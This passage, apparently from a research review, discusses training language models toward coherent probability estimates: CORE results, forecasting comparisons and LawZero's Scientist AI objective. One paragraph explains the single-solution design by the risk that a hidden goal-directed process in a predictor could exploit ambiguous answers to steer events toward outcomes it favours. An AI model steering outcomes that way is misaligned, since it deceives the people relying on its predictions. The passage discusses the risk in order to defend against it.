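Noh and colleagues checked for vagueness directly. On the original questions, the smallest model gave its top option an average probability of 63.7 percent before CORE and 63.8 percent after, so lower confidence cannot explain the result. The violation also fell among answers of similar confidence, from 9.3 points to 1.9 where the top option had a probability of at least 90 percent, and from 16.0 to 7.8 where it had less than 50 percent.

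They also checked whether the trained model had stopped using the image. Replacing the image with a blank one lowered the trained model's accuracy by 29.5 points and the untrained model's by 27.3, so the trained model depends on the image at least as much as the untrained one.

More seriously, a model can be consistently wrong, as the trained model sometimes is. One question is how many televisions hang on the wall of a room whose only television stands on a cabinet. The smallest model gave the wrong answer, "1", a probability of 0.93 both before and after training. Training raised its probability for "1 or 3" from 0.43 to 0.94, so its estimates became almost perfectly coherent but remained wrong.

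The design of the target makes such cases likely. With a label share of 0.3, the correct answer leads the target only if

0.3 × 0.95 > 0.7 × (wrong answer's probability − correct answer's probability)

where both probabilities come from the untrained model. The gap between them must therefore be less than 0.41. For the television question it was 0.91, so even if this had been a training question, the target would have given about 0.65 to "1" and 0.30 to the correct answer, "0". A larger label share would correct more confident mistakes, but at 0.5 it slightly worsened both calibration and coherence.

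Forecasting allows coherence and accuracy to be compared on the same questions. When Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to make each group of forecasts consistent, it removed every violation but made the Brier score 4.0 percent worse. Projection also removed every violation and improved the score by 2.8 percent. The trained model left some violations in place but improved the score much more than projection did, so a user who chose among these methods by coherence alone would reject the most accurate one.

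The objection is therefore right about coherence as a goal in itself, and a consistency penalty needs another term to tie the probabilities to evidence. CORE uses labels and the model's earlier answers for this, and Yuan and colleagues use outcomes and the original forecasts. The objection does not undermine the results for CORE or the trained forecaster, because both also became more accurate.

### Scientist AI and an objective with one solution

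LawZero's Scientist AI takes this requirement further, with a training objective that has exactly one best solution. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor that estimates the probability of statements about the world. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the distribution obtained by starting with prior probabilities for many possible models of the world and updating them on a fixed set of data. The objective must be zero when the Predictor gives the posterior probability for every question, and above zero otherwise.

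Scoring answers by their difference from the posterior penalizes both incoherent answers and coherent answers that ignore the data. The posterior is a single probability distribution, so it obeys the probability axioms, and any set of answers that violates them must differ from it somewhere. A uniform answer also obeys the axioms, but it scores above zero unless the data support it.

The consistency penalty uses intermediate statements. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help answer a question, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities. In the warm-front example, the Explainer might propose "a warm front arrives on Sunday". If the Predictor estimates a probability of 0.3 for the front, and 0.6 for Sunday being hottest with the front and 0.1 without it, these estimates imply 0.25 for Sunday being hottest. If its direct estimate is 0.40, the objective penalizes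 the mismatch. Lowering the direct estimate to 0.25 would restore consistency, but so would raising the front's probability to 0.6, so the data must determine which estimate changes.

LawZero wants a single solution for safety reasons. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the proposal, if several answers are equally valid, a hidden goal-directed process could choose among them to steer events toward an outcome it favours. This can happen, for example, when a question assumes something impossible. The probability of A given B is P(A and B)/P(B), which is 0/0 if B cannot happen, so any answer would satisfy the rule.

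The guarantee applies to the ideal solution, not to any network that training is likely to produce. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that computing the posterior exactly is usually intractable and that the Predictor will never represent a fully consistent distribution in practice. Their argument for accuracy assumes that the Predictor approaches the posterior as training continues. They also expect that its quick, direct answers may be incoherent, and they rely on averaging over the Explainer's statements to improve them.

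The closest empirical evidence comes from Potash's test of frontier models that had not received this training. On such questions, a training penalty for inconsistency would have little to correct in the two most coherent models. In the others, the persistent gaps mostly varied from item to item, so training would have to change individual judgments, not just a bias shared across items. Rebuilding answers from intermediate statements did not reliably make these models more accurate.

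These results describe the problem the objective is meant to solve, but they cannot show whether it works. One suitable test would be to fine-tune an existing language model with the Scientist AI objective, as Bengio and colleagues suggest, and run Potash's questions before and after. This would show whether the gaps shrink. Because every question has an exact answer, it would also show whether the model had become more accurate or only more consistent.
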